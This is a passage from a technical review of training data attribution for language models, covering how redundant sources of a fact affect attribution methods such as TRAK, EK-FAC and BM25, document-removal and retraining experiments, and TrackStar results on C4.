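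The difference between the tasks is probably due to their answer words. With log-odds gradients, the highest-scoring tokens are mostly those that match the answer. In function bindings, each answer symbol belongs to one fact, so a method that finds the documents containing v2 has nearly found the documents about f2. A supporting document repeats v2 several times while a distractor contains it once, which raises the supporting document's score when the score averages ten tokens. In the routing task, "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in the documents for all 50 rules, so matching the answer does little to identify which rule a document states.

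Natural facts probably fall in between. "Warsaw" is a rarer word than "Cedar" is in the routing documents, but it also appears in many texts that never mention Marie Curie. The near-perfect scores on function bindings therefore probably overstate how well the repair would find the sources of her birthplace. Choosing the number of tokens to keep is also difficult, because the best number was larger for the routing rules than for the functions, and a developer has no list of a natural fact's sources to tune it on.

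### What else changes with the number of documents

The fixed budget of about 1,000 training steps keeps each fact at about 200 exposures, which separates redundancy from exposure better than most experiments do. But as m rises from 1 to 50, the number of passes over each document falls from 200 to 4, and the pool of documents to search grows 50-fold. Either change could lower recall even if redundancy had no effect.

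The paper also has results for 25 and 100 facts, which Yu and colleagues used to show that the number of facts matters less than the number of documents per fact. Comparing these runs helps separate the effect of redundancy from that of collection size, because some of them have the same total number of documents and the same number of passes. The following scores are for function bindings without the repair.

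| Documents per fact × facts | Documents in total | Passes per document | Dense TRAK, 4,000 numbers | Layerwise TRAK | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 250 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10 × 25 | 250 | 40 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 × 50 | 500 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 30 × 50 | 1,500 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The first two rows have the same collection size and number of passes, but the second has twice as many documents per fact. All three methods did 12 to 26 points worse in the second row, although random ranking does slightly better with 25 facts than with 50. Layerwise TRAK gives the clearest evidence that redundancy itself lowers recall. With ten documents per fact, its recall was about the same in a collection of 250 documents as in one of 1,000, and it changed only when the number of documents per fact changed.

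With ten documents per fact, however, going from 50 facts to 100 lowered EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22, a bigger loss than going from ten documents per fact to thirty. So we can't assume that redundancy caused EK-FAC's decline in the main experiment. A larger collection with fewer passes over each document may explain most of it. For dense TRAK, both collection size and redundancy seem to matter.

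The single-document models are also a poor baseline. Two hundred passes over 50 documents damaged their general ability. Yu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model gives ordinary text lower probabilities. It was 5.9 for the original model, 44 for the single-document function models, and 1,107 when the collection included distractors. With five or more documents per fact and no distractors, it was between 13 and 22. The sample was only 226 tokens of English, so the exact ratios mean little, but fine-tuning also lowered performance on MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions. One function model with ten documents per fact scored 31.5%, compared with 49.5% for the original model. The single-document function models also had a higher learning rate than the rest. The m = 1 column of the results therefore comes from unusually overtrained models,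 so it is hard to attribute the change from one document to five to redundancy alone.

The documents for a fact are less varied than fifty articles by different people would be. One language model wrote all the function documents from one prompt, and they cycle through seven genres. For the routing rules, Yu and colleagues requested 28 wordings of each rule and discarded faulty ones, so some sentences must recur across fifty documents. This similarity probably makes TRAK's scores shrink faster than they would for independent articles.

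BM25 scores perfectly mostly because the function names are unique. Every document that mentions f2 also gives its value, whereas most texts that mention Marie Curie don't state her birthplace. The routing rules have a similar weakness because each one has its own set of property words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for datasets in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut. *DATE-LM* tries to reduce BM25's advantage with a "counterfactual" test, in which the training texts describe a coherent set of false facts.

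### Scoring faults and divided credit

Most of the drop in recall on function bindings comes from scoring faults that researchers can repair. After repairs to the loss and the token average, Grad-Dot and EK-FAC found practically all fifty documents supporting a fact, so sharing credit among fifty documents does not by itself make them impossible to find. Layerwise TRAK is stronger evidence, because its inverse matrix does divide credit among similar documents, yet its recall at m = 50 rose from 0.37 to 0.91. The scores presumably still shrink as m grows, but with less noise the supporting documents continue to rank highest.

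Dense TRAK keeps the error that random compression adds to dot products. This error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so going from 4,000 dimensions to 126,976 should cut it by a factor of about 5.6. If each supporting document's score falls as 1/m, the wider version should reach the same recall with 5.6 times as many documents. It scored 0.52 with thirty documents and the narrow version scored 0.53 with five, which fits well. But the wider version still scored 0.51 with fifty documents, while the narrow version fell to 0.24 with ten, so this calculation doesn't explain everything.

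Recall@N depends only on the order of the documents, so when the order is right, researchers have to measure influence directly to see whether the credit is divided. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, did this for GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and 1,500 question–answer records. A thousand records were unique, and the other 500 came in 100 groups of five, each with one original answer and four near-duplicates that had one answer token replaced by a random token. The researchers fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model, each on a random half of the records, and compared the loss on a record between the models that had trained on it and those that had not.

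As more documents contain the same information, the model learns it better and each document has less effect. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.495 for a record with four near-duplicates. But the model reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the true text, from 0 to 1) of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for the unique answers.

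Influence fell much less here than in the toy model. With five interchangeable sources and random halves of the data, the toy model predicts that each document has a sixteenth of the influence of a single source. Under Bai and Zhi's leave-one-out result, each document's influence would be exactly zero if the other four were always present. The near-duplicates are not quite interchangeable, since each altered record has a token that can be learned only from that record, and the loss falls gradually instead of in one step. Both predictions are probably too low for real paraphrases.

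Near-duplicates shared the influence on a record but still ranked highest. For the record with near-duplicates that Meeus and colleagues examined closely, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four near-duplicates. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. In a similar experiment with 1,000 image classifiers, a photo and its near-duplicate had almost identical influence on the prediction for that photo, 0.6680 and 0.6681. A method that aims to predict influence should therefore give small, similar scores to all the sources of a fact, and a developer who expects one document to stand out would wrongly conclude that the method had found nothing.

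This experiment measured a record's influence on the model's memory of that same record, which is easier to detect than influence on a reworded question. It also had only five sources per group. Whether the ranking would hold with hundreds of sources depends on how large the noise in the scores is compared with each document's share of the influence, which shrinks as sources are added.

### Beyond fifty documents

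CATT can't answer that question because it stops at fifty documents per fact and never ranks more than 10,000 documents in total. Its other measure, AUC, gives some idea of the difficulty in a larger corpus. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supporting document ranks above a randomly chosen other document. Averaged over m, dense TRAK had an AUC of 0.80 on function bindings. If the same score distribution held in a corpus of a million documents, an average supporting document would have 200,000 others above it. The repaired methods' AUC of 1.00 is rounded and could be as low as 0.995, which would put 5,000 others above it.

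Testing many more documents per fact with the same design would take a lot of compute. Computing the EK-FAC and plain gradient scores takes about 7.7 hours per thousand documents on one A100 GPU, so 50 facts with a thousand documents each would take about 16 days per trained model. The fixed 1,000 training steps also cover each document only once at 200 documents per fact, so using more documents would require increasing the number of exposures to each fact as well.

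An attribution test could also use the *Hubble* models, which Wei and colleagues propose for research on unlearning and on detecting whether a text was in the training data. They inserted known texts up to 256 times into a pretraining corpus after removing documents that matched those texts, so the counts should be close to exact. They also released models trained on paraphrases. The test would have to search a corpus of 100 billion tokens, about 80,000 times as large as CATT's biggest collection.

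## Removing documents and retraining

Retrieval scores can't show which documents changed a model's answer, so some researchers also delete documents, retrain the model and compare the results. Park and colleagues did this in 2023 on FTRACE-TREX, the non-synthetic half of FTRACE, and found that deleting the documents that state a fact had surprisingly little effect.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. On the retrieval test, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77, against 0.42 for TRAK. The team then made three reduced training sets. The first lacked the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact (17,914 in total), the second lacked BM25's top 500 for each fact (18,146), and the third lacked every annotated supporting example (10,780). Averaged over eight models,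 accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34% without TRAK's selection, by 10% without BM25's and by 12% without the supporting examples.

Park and colleagues concluded that flaws in the benchmark explained TRAK's weak retrieval score. They thought the annotations might contain errors, but doubted that errors alone could account for such a large gap. A model might also combine two facts, as in the pyramid example, or learn from the form of a sentence. It could learn from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" to call a person from Korea Korean.

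The comparison had two weaknesses. TRAK's selection contained about 7,000 more examples than the annotated set, so removing it had more chances to lower accuracy. Park and colleagues also measured every drop from 100%, because they had chosen 50 facts that the original fine-tuned model answered correctly. A second model trained on the same full data would probably miss some of those facts by chance.

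### A repetition with a retrained control

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and corrected both problems. They again used mT5-small and 50 facts, with 11,522 annotated supporting examples, or about 230 per fact. They chose only facts that the model already answered correctly halfway through fine-tuning, to avoid facts it got right by chance late in training. Every method removed the same number of examples, cycling through the facts and taking each one's next-ranked example until it reached that number. They retrained with up to eight random seeds per selection.

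They also retrained on the full data with eight new seeds. These control models answered between 80% and 92% of the 50 facts, with an average of 86%, so a drop measured from 100% would include 14 points not caused by removal. If the same was true in 2023, the models trained without the supporting examples, at 88%, did no worse than controls would have. Removing the examples TRAK selected would still have lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

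The table shows the results of removing 11,522 examples, or 0.7% of the training set. Drops are in percentage points below the control, with one standard error across seeds.

| Selection removed | Share of a fact's supporting examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated supporting examples | 100% | 9 ± 3 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 | 2.4 |
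| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 ± 2 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 ± 4 | 11.7 |
| Grad-Dot, as published | 8% | 7 ± 3 | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds, top ten tokens | 18% | 23 ± 2 | 7.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 ± 2 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 28% | 46 ± 3 | 13.9 |

Removing every supporting example lowered accuracy by 9 points, or four to five facts out of fifty. The retrained models still answered roughly three quarters of the questions correctly, although their fine-tuning data no longer contained any annotated statement of the facts. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected with log-odds gradients lowered accuracy by 46 points, even though 72% of the average fact's supporting examples remained. Removing only the top 2,000 of these, 40 per fact, lowered it by 20 points.

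The difference between BM25's 15 points and the annotated set's 9 is within the noise, since both come from only three seeds. The standard errors also exclude variation from sampling these 50 facts. Neither problem changes the main result, because the gap between 9 and 46 is many times larger than the standard errors.

Using log-odds gradients mattered more in this test than token selection. Dropping the confidence factor increased the damage from removing the documents TRAK selected by 32 points. Scoring by the top ten tokens changed the results for EK-FAC and Grad-Dot by at most six points. TRAK's published score did worse than in 2023, perhaps because Yu and colleagues computed it from one model instead of averaging ten.

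### Why the supporting examples mattered so little

These results are impossible in the toy model, where one source is enough. A fact with 230 interchangeable sources would survive losing 28% of them and disappear if all were removed. In the actual results, full removal had little effect and partial removal had a large one, so the model depended mostly on examples other than the annotated ones.

The answers may have come from pretraining. The pretrained model's top answer was wrong for all 50 facts, but the right one may have ranked second or third, and its pretraining data included the same Wikipedia abstracts. Fine-tuning on any set of birthplaces could then have been enough to make the model give a birthplace it had already partly learned. This fits the small effect of removing the annotated examples, but neither team tested it. They could have repeated the removal on FTRACE's invented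 facts, which the model can't have learned in pretraining.

Another possibility is that some sources are unlabelled, since the T-REx labels were generated automatically, as Chang and colleagues note. BM25's selection gives a rough check, because word matching should also find sentences that state the fact without a label. Removing that selection took out a quarter fewer of the annotated examples and did slightly more damage, as expected if some sources lacked labels. But the difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence, and word matching would miss sentences that only imply the fact.

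The strongest evidence is for documents that teach an answer pattern. Yu and colleagues also checked the other 8,387 facts that fine-tuning had taught the model. Of these, 5,797 share a relation, such as "place of birth", with one of the fifty. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected by log-odds lowered accuracy on those facts by 14 to 15 points. On the rest, removing any of the selections changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Some of the highest-ranked examples therefore seem to teach the model how to answer a type of question.

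This can explain only part of the damage, because the drop on the fifty facts was about three times as large as the drop on their neighbours. Some of the remainder may come from the answer word. Log-odds gradients favour examples that contain it, and a model that has lost hundreds of examples with the answer "French" may become less likely to output "French". Removing random examples with the same relation and answer would test this. If that did as much damage, the rankings would contain little information about individual facts.

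*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the SOURCE paper, uses a control of this kind. For 100 test cases that the model classified correctly under all five random seeds, it removed the training examples that each method ranked highest, retrained with three seeds and counted how many cases the new models misclassified. The random baseline removed examples from the same class as the test case, so a method had to do better than choosing examples by class alone.

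*DATE-LM* found the same mismatch between retrieval and removal in its own version of the FTRACE test, which used 285 real facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 found 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, and LESS, a method that compares gradients, found 4%. Yet the model still gave 39% of the answers after retraining without BM25's top ten examples, and only 29% after retraining without LESS's. The gaps were similar on two smaller models.

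Park and colleagues found a similar result outside language models. They trained a model to match images with captions, removed the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest for one target pair, and retrained it. The model's similarity score for the target image and its caption fell by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs that looked most similar to the target lowered the score by only 0.11.

### Altered facts in DATE-LM

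Altered facts avoid the problem of leftover knowledge, because a model can't have learned a false answer from pretraining if nobody else states it. *DATE-LM* built such a test from simple factual statements. It used 20 replacements, such as Canada for Italy and guitar for piano, and applied each one to half of the training examples with the original answer. One altered example says that the cheese Caciocavallo was created in Canada. The training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated ones and about 62 altered ones per replacement.

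The test used questions for which the fine-tuned model gave the altered answer in all five runs. For instance, it said that the chocolate maker Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. This claim need not appear in any training example, because the model learned to answer "Canada" where "Italy" would be right. DATE-LM deliberately tests the kind of answer pattern that appeared by accident in FTRACE-TREX, and its "supporting" examples are supporting documents only in a loose sense.

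The researchers removed the top ten examples per entity, retrained and measured how often the altered answers remained. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with recall and reciprocal rank from the retrieval test:

| Method | Recall@50 | MRR | Altered answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 27% |
| Representation similarity | 0.63 | 0.97 | 20% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.23 | 0.30 | 33% |
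| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1% |
| LESS | 0.49 | 0.99 | 23% |

Representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity retrieved the altered examples equally well, but removing the documents each method selected had very different effects. On the two models with about a billion parameters, the gradient methods mostly did better than BM25, but by smaller margins. For Pythia-1B, the remaining rates ranged from 12% to 18%.

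The test has no control that retrains on the full data. The questions were selected so that the starting rate is 100%, but the altered answers were fragile, at least in the small models. Before that selection, Pythia-1B gave them on only 9% of the validation questions and Llama-3.2-1B on 14%. A model retrained with no documents removed might well lose many of them. The five runs in the results all use the same retrained model and repeat only the questions, so they do not average out chance differences in training.

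We can therefore compare the methods with each other but can't say how much damage any of them did. The 1% for gradient cosine similarity is especially hard to interpret. A model trained without any altered examples gave altered answers to 2% of the validation questions, so this removal apparently erased the behaviour, even though about 50 of the 62 altered examples per entity remained in the training data. The method may have selected examples very well, or the training run may have been unusual, and we would need more seeds to tell which.

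### Removing some sources and removing all of them

The obvious experiment for a planted fact is to remove one source, then half, then all, retraining each time. The nested collections in CATT approximate this when read from largest to smallest. In that order, losing most of the documents damages a routing rule far more than a function binding.

The comparison understates the effect of an ordinary deletion because Yu and colleagues kept the number of exposures per fact roughly constant. An ordinary deletion of 45 of 50 documents would also remove 90% of the exposures.

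Researchers have tested natural facts by removing whole sets of sources from pretraining data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) grouped trivia questions from TriviaQA by how many relevant documents each had in the web corpus C4. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each group, removed all their relevant documents and retrained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal and barely changed on those that had few.

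Removing documents barely lowered accuracy on the rare facts because the original model had mostly failed to learn them, not because they were more robust. A group removal can have no effect either because the fact has other sources or because the model never knew it, and only the original model's accuracy distinguishes the two cases. The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers compared only the questions whose documents they had removed, but this doesn't fully correct for the shorter training.

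Removing all sources requires a rule for finding them. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, compared several such rules. They took a model pretrained on English and continued its training on 60 billion tokens of Persian, to see which facts it would carry over from one language to the other. For 500 facts they filtered the Persian text in different ways:

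- Co-occurrence removal deletes every sentence that contains both the subject and the object, in any spelling. For Einstein and physics this means two forms of the name combined with five Persian forms of the word.
- Subject removal deletes every sentence that mentions the subject at all.
- Template replacement swaps those sentences for neutral ones that keep the name but say nothing about the fact.

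A control corpus lost a similar amount of random text but kept every sentence about the 500 facts. Removing co-occurrences cut only 0.6% of the Persian tokens and did not eliminate the signal of the facts. Under the strictest condition, most facts that the model knew in English did not carry over. Sentences that mention only the subject evidently still help a model choose the right answer. For example, a passage that places a poet in one city's literary circles makes that city a better guess for the birthplace.

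The choice of wrong answers also affected the results. Oji and colleagues scored the model on picking the right object from five candidates. When they drew the wrong candidates at random, the model could succeed by matching a Persian name with an Iranian city. It scored much lower when the wrong candidates were four other Iranian cities. A removal test with easy wrong candidates would therefore make knowledge appear to survive when only a general association does.

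Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a procedure that needs less compute and works on models with published checkpoints. They pick facts that the model learned between two checkpoints, find the documents from that stretch of training that mention both the subject and the object, edit them and retrain over that stretch alone. For the capital of France, the edit only has to ensure that "Paris" and "France" no longer appear together. Nadkarni and colleagues found that such matching rules do not fully explain what the model learned. Mentions from before the first checkpoint, which the procedure does not edit, may also be part of the cause.

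### How many documents must go before an answer flips

*Datamodels* (2022) defines the data support of a prediction as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes newly trained models get the prediction wrong on average. In the toy model, a fact's data support is all m of its sources, which is one document for a single-source planted fact and thousands for a famous natural one. If learning the fact takes at least t documents, the support contains m − t + 1 documents.

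Nobody can try every subset, so the researchers used datamodel weights to choose which examples to remove. For each test image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they removed the 10, 20, 40 and so on examples with the largest weights and retrained each time. They interpolated to estimate how many removals would flip the prediction, then added 20% to be safe. Retraining without that many of the top-weighted examples caused an error on more than 90% of 300 test images.

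For half of the images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to flip the prediction. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. With the best alternative ranking method, the same fifth took over 600 removals, so the estimate of a prediction's support depends heavily on the method that chooses what to remove. Every such estimate is an upper limit, since a better choice might flip the prediction with fewer removals. In the FTRACE-TREX results, for example, removing the annotated examples (230 on average) was not enough for many of the fifty facts, while removing the same average number chosen by EK-FAC was.

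In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) used influence functions to find sets of training examples whose removal would flip a simple text classifier's prediction. The sets were often small. Their size correlated with the model's confidence but also gave information that confidence did not, which suggests that a confident answer may still rest on few examples. Yang and colleagues propose showing people the set so that they can contest a prediction, for instance by pointing out mislabeled examples.

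Datamodels also handled group removals better than the theory of duplicates would suggest. On CIFAR-10, when between 10 and 1,280 images were removed, the sum of their weights had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the change in output. Adding up weights can therefore work when examples are related but not interchangeable. Unlike influence functions, the weights also already reflected large removals, because they came from models trained on random halves of the data.

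Near-duplicates are harder to detect, as expected from the arithmetic of random subsets. For one CIFAR-10 image, datamodels fitted on random 10% subsets of the training data found a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted on random 50% subsets missed. The researchers suspect that smaller subsets reveal effects that depend on larger groups of examples.

For half of the test images, changing the labels of 35 chosen training examples was enough to flip the prediction, while flipping it by removing examples took about 250. If language models behave similarly, DATE-LM's altered examples have a stronger effect than deletion, and ten of them may matter more than ten deleted sources of a true fact.

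### Seed noise and results of zero

The chance differences between training runs come from the random initialisation and the order of the examples. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found this noise too large to measure the effect of one document from one pair of models. They instead trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of two million documents, and repeated this for three corpora. The counterfactual memorisation of a document x is the difference

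$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,M(x)\mid x \text{ in the training set}\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,M(x)\mid x \text{ not in it}\,]$$

where M(x) is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. The same 400 models serve for every document, since each document is present in about 100 of them and absent from about 300. Rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely once each group had about 96 models.

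In RealNews, a collection of news articles, an all-capitals report on job discrimination had a memorisation score of 0.65. An article about stock options in one company scored only 0.036, because the site had published almost the same text about other companies, and models trained without that article had usually seen several of the near-copies. Among the 38,000 or so articles with near-duplicates, memorisation fell as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Some badly formatted texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

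Zhang and colleagues measured influence on other texts in the same way. One news report had an influence of 0.38 on a nearly identical report outside the training data. They attribute the low influence of each template article to the many similar articles that share its template. They could see no relationship between the paired texts below 0.02, so noise dominates below roughly that level. In the toy model with random quarters of the data, each of ten interchangeable sources has 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, of the influence of a sole source. That would reduce even 0.38 to 0.028, and a few more sources would bring it below 0.02.

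Removal tests on individual facts have much less data. Suppose that removing one of a fact's many sources lowers the chance of a correct answer from 86% to 85%. Detecting this drop reliably for one fact would take about 19,000 models trained with the document and as many trained without it. An experiment with 50 facts and eight seeds has 400 answers for each condition. If these answers were independent, the experiment would usually miss any drop smaller than seven or eight percentage points.

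When researchers remove a few of a fact's many sources, retrain, and see no change, they can't conclude that those documents had no influence. The remaining sources may have been enough to teach the fact, in which case the removed ones contributed but were not necessary. The removal may also have lowered the answer's probability by less than the noise. Or the probability may have fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer, which would leave accuracy the same.

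Researchers can record the probability of the answer as well as whether it is right, since influence functions predict changes in smooth quantities and not in accuracy. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats whether its own method also predicts changes in accuracy as an open question and tests it. The researchers removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set, removed the same number at random as a baseline, and fine-tuned the model five times on each version.

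Researchers can reduce noise by pairing runs. In the leave-one-out test in *LoRIF*, the full-data model and the reduced models for each seed share the same initialisation, shuffling and division into batches, so most of the chance differences cancel out. *LoRIF* also picks its 50 removable examples at random before computing any scores. If researchers test only the documents that a method ranks highest, they learn nothing about influential documents that the method missed.

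Removing larger groups of documents instead raises the signal, and it is the natural choice for a fact with many sources. However, a larger group is more likely to include documents that teach something else, the weakness FTRACE-TREX exposed. A careful test would therefore also measure the damage to other facts with the same relation, as Yu and colleagues did.

### Repeated evidence in a document that a model reads

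Researchers can also cover a fact's sources in a document they show to a trained model, which requires no retraining or changes to the training data. *One Fact, Many Places* did this with pages from reports, filings and papers. For each question, the model saw six pages, including the page marked as the source of the answer and, where the document repeats the fact, another passage that states it. The researchers then put a grey box over either the marked passage or every passage that states the fact, and asked again.

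The researchers tested three models on page images and one on text. Of the answers that were correct with nothing hidden, 76% to 94% stayed correct when only the marked passage was hidden, and 20% to 53% stayed correct when all the copies were hidden. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, hiding one copy made the fact look irrelevant even though hiding every copy changed the answer. Hiding random lines of the same total area had a much smaller effect.

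The researchers distinguish whether the model needed a particular passage from whether its answer depended on the fact at all. Hiding one copy of the fact answers only the first question, and the second requires hiding every copy. Neither test can show which of two copies the model used, and neither can removing documents from the training data.

ContextCite, an additive attribution method, also divided the credit. It hides random parts of the text many times and fits a score for each part. When a copy was present, the marked passage received about a third of the score it received without one. All the copies together received about as much as a single passage that is the only source. This resembles the equal shares of the Shapley value in the toy model.

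The parallel is limited because a model can obtain a fact much more easily by reading a document than by training on it. One remaining copy in the text it reads is usually enough for the model to answer, whereas a single exposure during pretraining rarely is. A retrained model may therefore fail to learn a fact when most of its sources are removed, even if a few remain. The researchers could also mark every copy in six pages, which nobody can do for a corpus of billions of documents.

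Masking and retraining also differ in noise. Masking leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so each comparison uses the same model. GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers could not set to answer deterministically, switched between right and wrong on only 3% of the control questions when given identical input. By comparison, mT5-small lost 14% of the selected facts when Yu and colleagues retrained it on identical data.

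Prior knowledge complicates both settings. Among facts that had no copy elsewhere, 11% to 33% of the correct answers stayed correct after the researchers hid their only marked source. In some cases the fact was still visible in a figure, and in others the model may have known it already. To check for prior knowledge, the researchers asked the questions without any document. The equivalent check in a training experiment requires a model that never saw any of the fact's sources, which is easy to arrange for an invented fact but very hard for a widely repeated one such as Marie Curie's birthplace.

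## Natural facts at pretraining scale

Retraining a large model without every passage that states a famous fact is rarely practical, so most evidence about such facts comes from models that are already trained. Researchers take an answer the model gives, score the passages in its training corpus and examine the highest-ranked ones. In their TrackStar study, Chang and colleagues scored every passage their model had trained on and sorted the results by how often each fact occurs in the corpus.

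### How often a fact occurs

The models had 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on two passes through C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. The compressed gradients of all the passages took up 87 terabytes.

The facts came from T-REx, and prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" turned them into sentences to complete. For the attribution test, Chang and colleagues sampled 5,415 facts from six frequency groups, which ranged from 1–10 occurrences in C4 to 100,000–1,000,000. Each group had 1,000 facts except the highest, which had 415. They limited how often one answer, such as "USA", could recur, and allowed at most 100 facts per group that all three models got wrong. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, therefore completed about 71% of the sampled facts correctly, compared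 with 32.4% of the full set.

An "occurrence" here is a C4 passage that contains at least one known name for each of the fact's two entities. Counting these passages overstates how often the corpus states the fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, which used a similar counting method, provides the best estimate of the size of this error. It sampled 300 trivia questions and examined one matching document for each. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% were relevant but insufficient, such as a page saying that William Van Alen designed the Chrysler Building but not that it was the tallest brick building in 1930. The other 40% were not useful.

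At that rate, a fact with 1,000 occurrences has about 330 supporting documents. The share in C4 may well be lower, because the trivia study used software that tries to identify which person or place a name refers to, while Chang and colleagues matched strings. String matching can also miss supporting documents that use "she" or an unlisted spelling, but it probably overcounts much more than it undercounts.

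### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues measured influence with the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and records the change in the answer's probability. They used the same settings as in pretraining, tested each of the top ten passages separately, and averaged the changes over passages and facts. The score is weak evidence of what would happen if the passage had never been in the corpus.

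If a model has memorised a planted fact from a single document so well that it gives the answer a probability of 0.99, the document's tail-patch score can't exceed one percentage point, because the probability can't rise above 1. Yet deleting the document before training could lower the probability by almost 99 points. For a natural fact with a thousand sources and an answer probability of 0.6, one more training step on one of those sources might raise the probability by two points, but deleting that source before training would have no measurable effect, because 999 others would remain.

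The test also records the gain immediately after the step, whereas the Mars experiment showed that such gains fade as training continues. The step uses only that passage, while in pretraining the passage would share a step with a batch of 1,024 sequences. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point in its conclusion that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

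The tail-patch test probably also favours gradient methods, because a gradient score estimates how much a small training step on a document would help the query, which is close to what the test measures. BM25 has no such advantage. But a plain gradient dot product, which should be the most direct estimate, scored almost nothing on C4, so the match is not perfect.

### Influence and retrieval scores

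Chang and colleagues first searched the 19.6 million annotated Wikipedia sentences in T-REx, then all of C4. The table uses their definition of recall@10, which requires at least one supporting passage in the top ten, and gives tail-patch scores in percentage points. Gecko is a Google model that turns texts into vectors for search. Gradient cosine is TrackStar without its curvature matrix.

| Method | Sentences: MRR | Sentences: recall@10 | Sentences: tail-patch | C4: MRR | C4: recall@10 | C4: tail-patch |
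|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated sentences | – | – | +0.52 | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71 | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at ranking a supporting passage near the top, but the passages TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability two to two and a half times as much. They also raised it more than the annotated sentences did, although those all state the fact. Park and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found the same mismatch by deleting documents and retraining. The gap between TrackStar and BM25 also appeared without averaging over ten passages, as TrackStar's top-ranked sentence scored +1.90 and BM25's scored +0.81.

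The result for annotated sentences is weaker evidence about training than the C4 results. The models trained on C4, not on the T-REx sentences, so they may never have read the Wikipedia sentences in this test. The score of +0.52 measures how much one more statement of the fact would help an already trained model. In the C4 results, every candidate passage was in the training data.

Both kinds of sentence scored higher on facts the model got wrong. The annotated sentences, which state the fact, scored +1.10 on facts the model got wrong and +0.32 on facts it got right, while TrackStar's choices scored +1.42 and +0.69. The annotated sentences were therefore 77% as effective as TrackStar's choices when the model did not know the answer, but only 46% as effective when it did. This is consistent with explicit statements helping most before the model has learned the fact. After that, much of the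 remaining gain may come from text that makes the answer word more likely in general.

Larger models and longer training also raised TrackStar's reciprocal rank. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on documents that state a fact, which would make fact tracing easier if the trend continues. But a change in gradient quality could produce the same trend, so a removal test is needed to check their conclusion.

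### Results by frequency

For facts that occur 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. The share of passages that stated the fact fell again for facts with 10,000 or more occurrences, as did the share that mentioned the entities at all.

The low share for rare facts is partly unavoidable. If a third of the matching passages state the fact, a fact with six occurrences has about two supporting documents, which can fill at most 20% of the top ten. This limit can't explain the drop for common facts, since a fact with 10,000 occurrences would have about 3,300 supporting documents by the same estimate.

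Chang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. One is that some queries are odd. For example, T-REx contains a place called City, which produces the prompt "City is located in the following country:", and it isn't clear how a model should read that. A prompt like this also ends up in the high-frequency groups by mistake, because the word "city" appears near the name of a country in an enormous number of passages. The true redundancy for such queries may be tiny.

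The other reason is saturation. The model probably learned early that Munich is in Germany, so the gradients for this fact were small by the end of training. TrackStar's top result for the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

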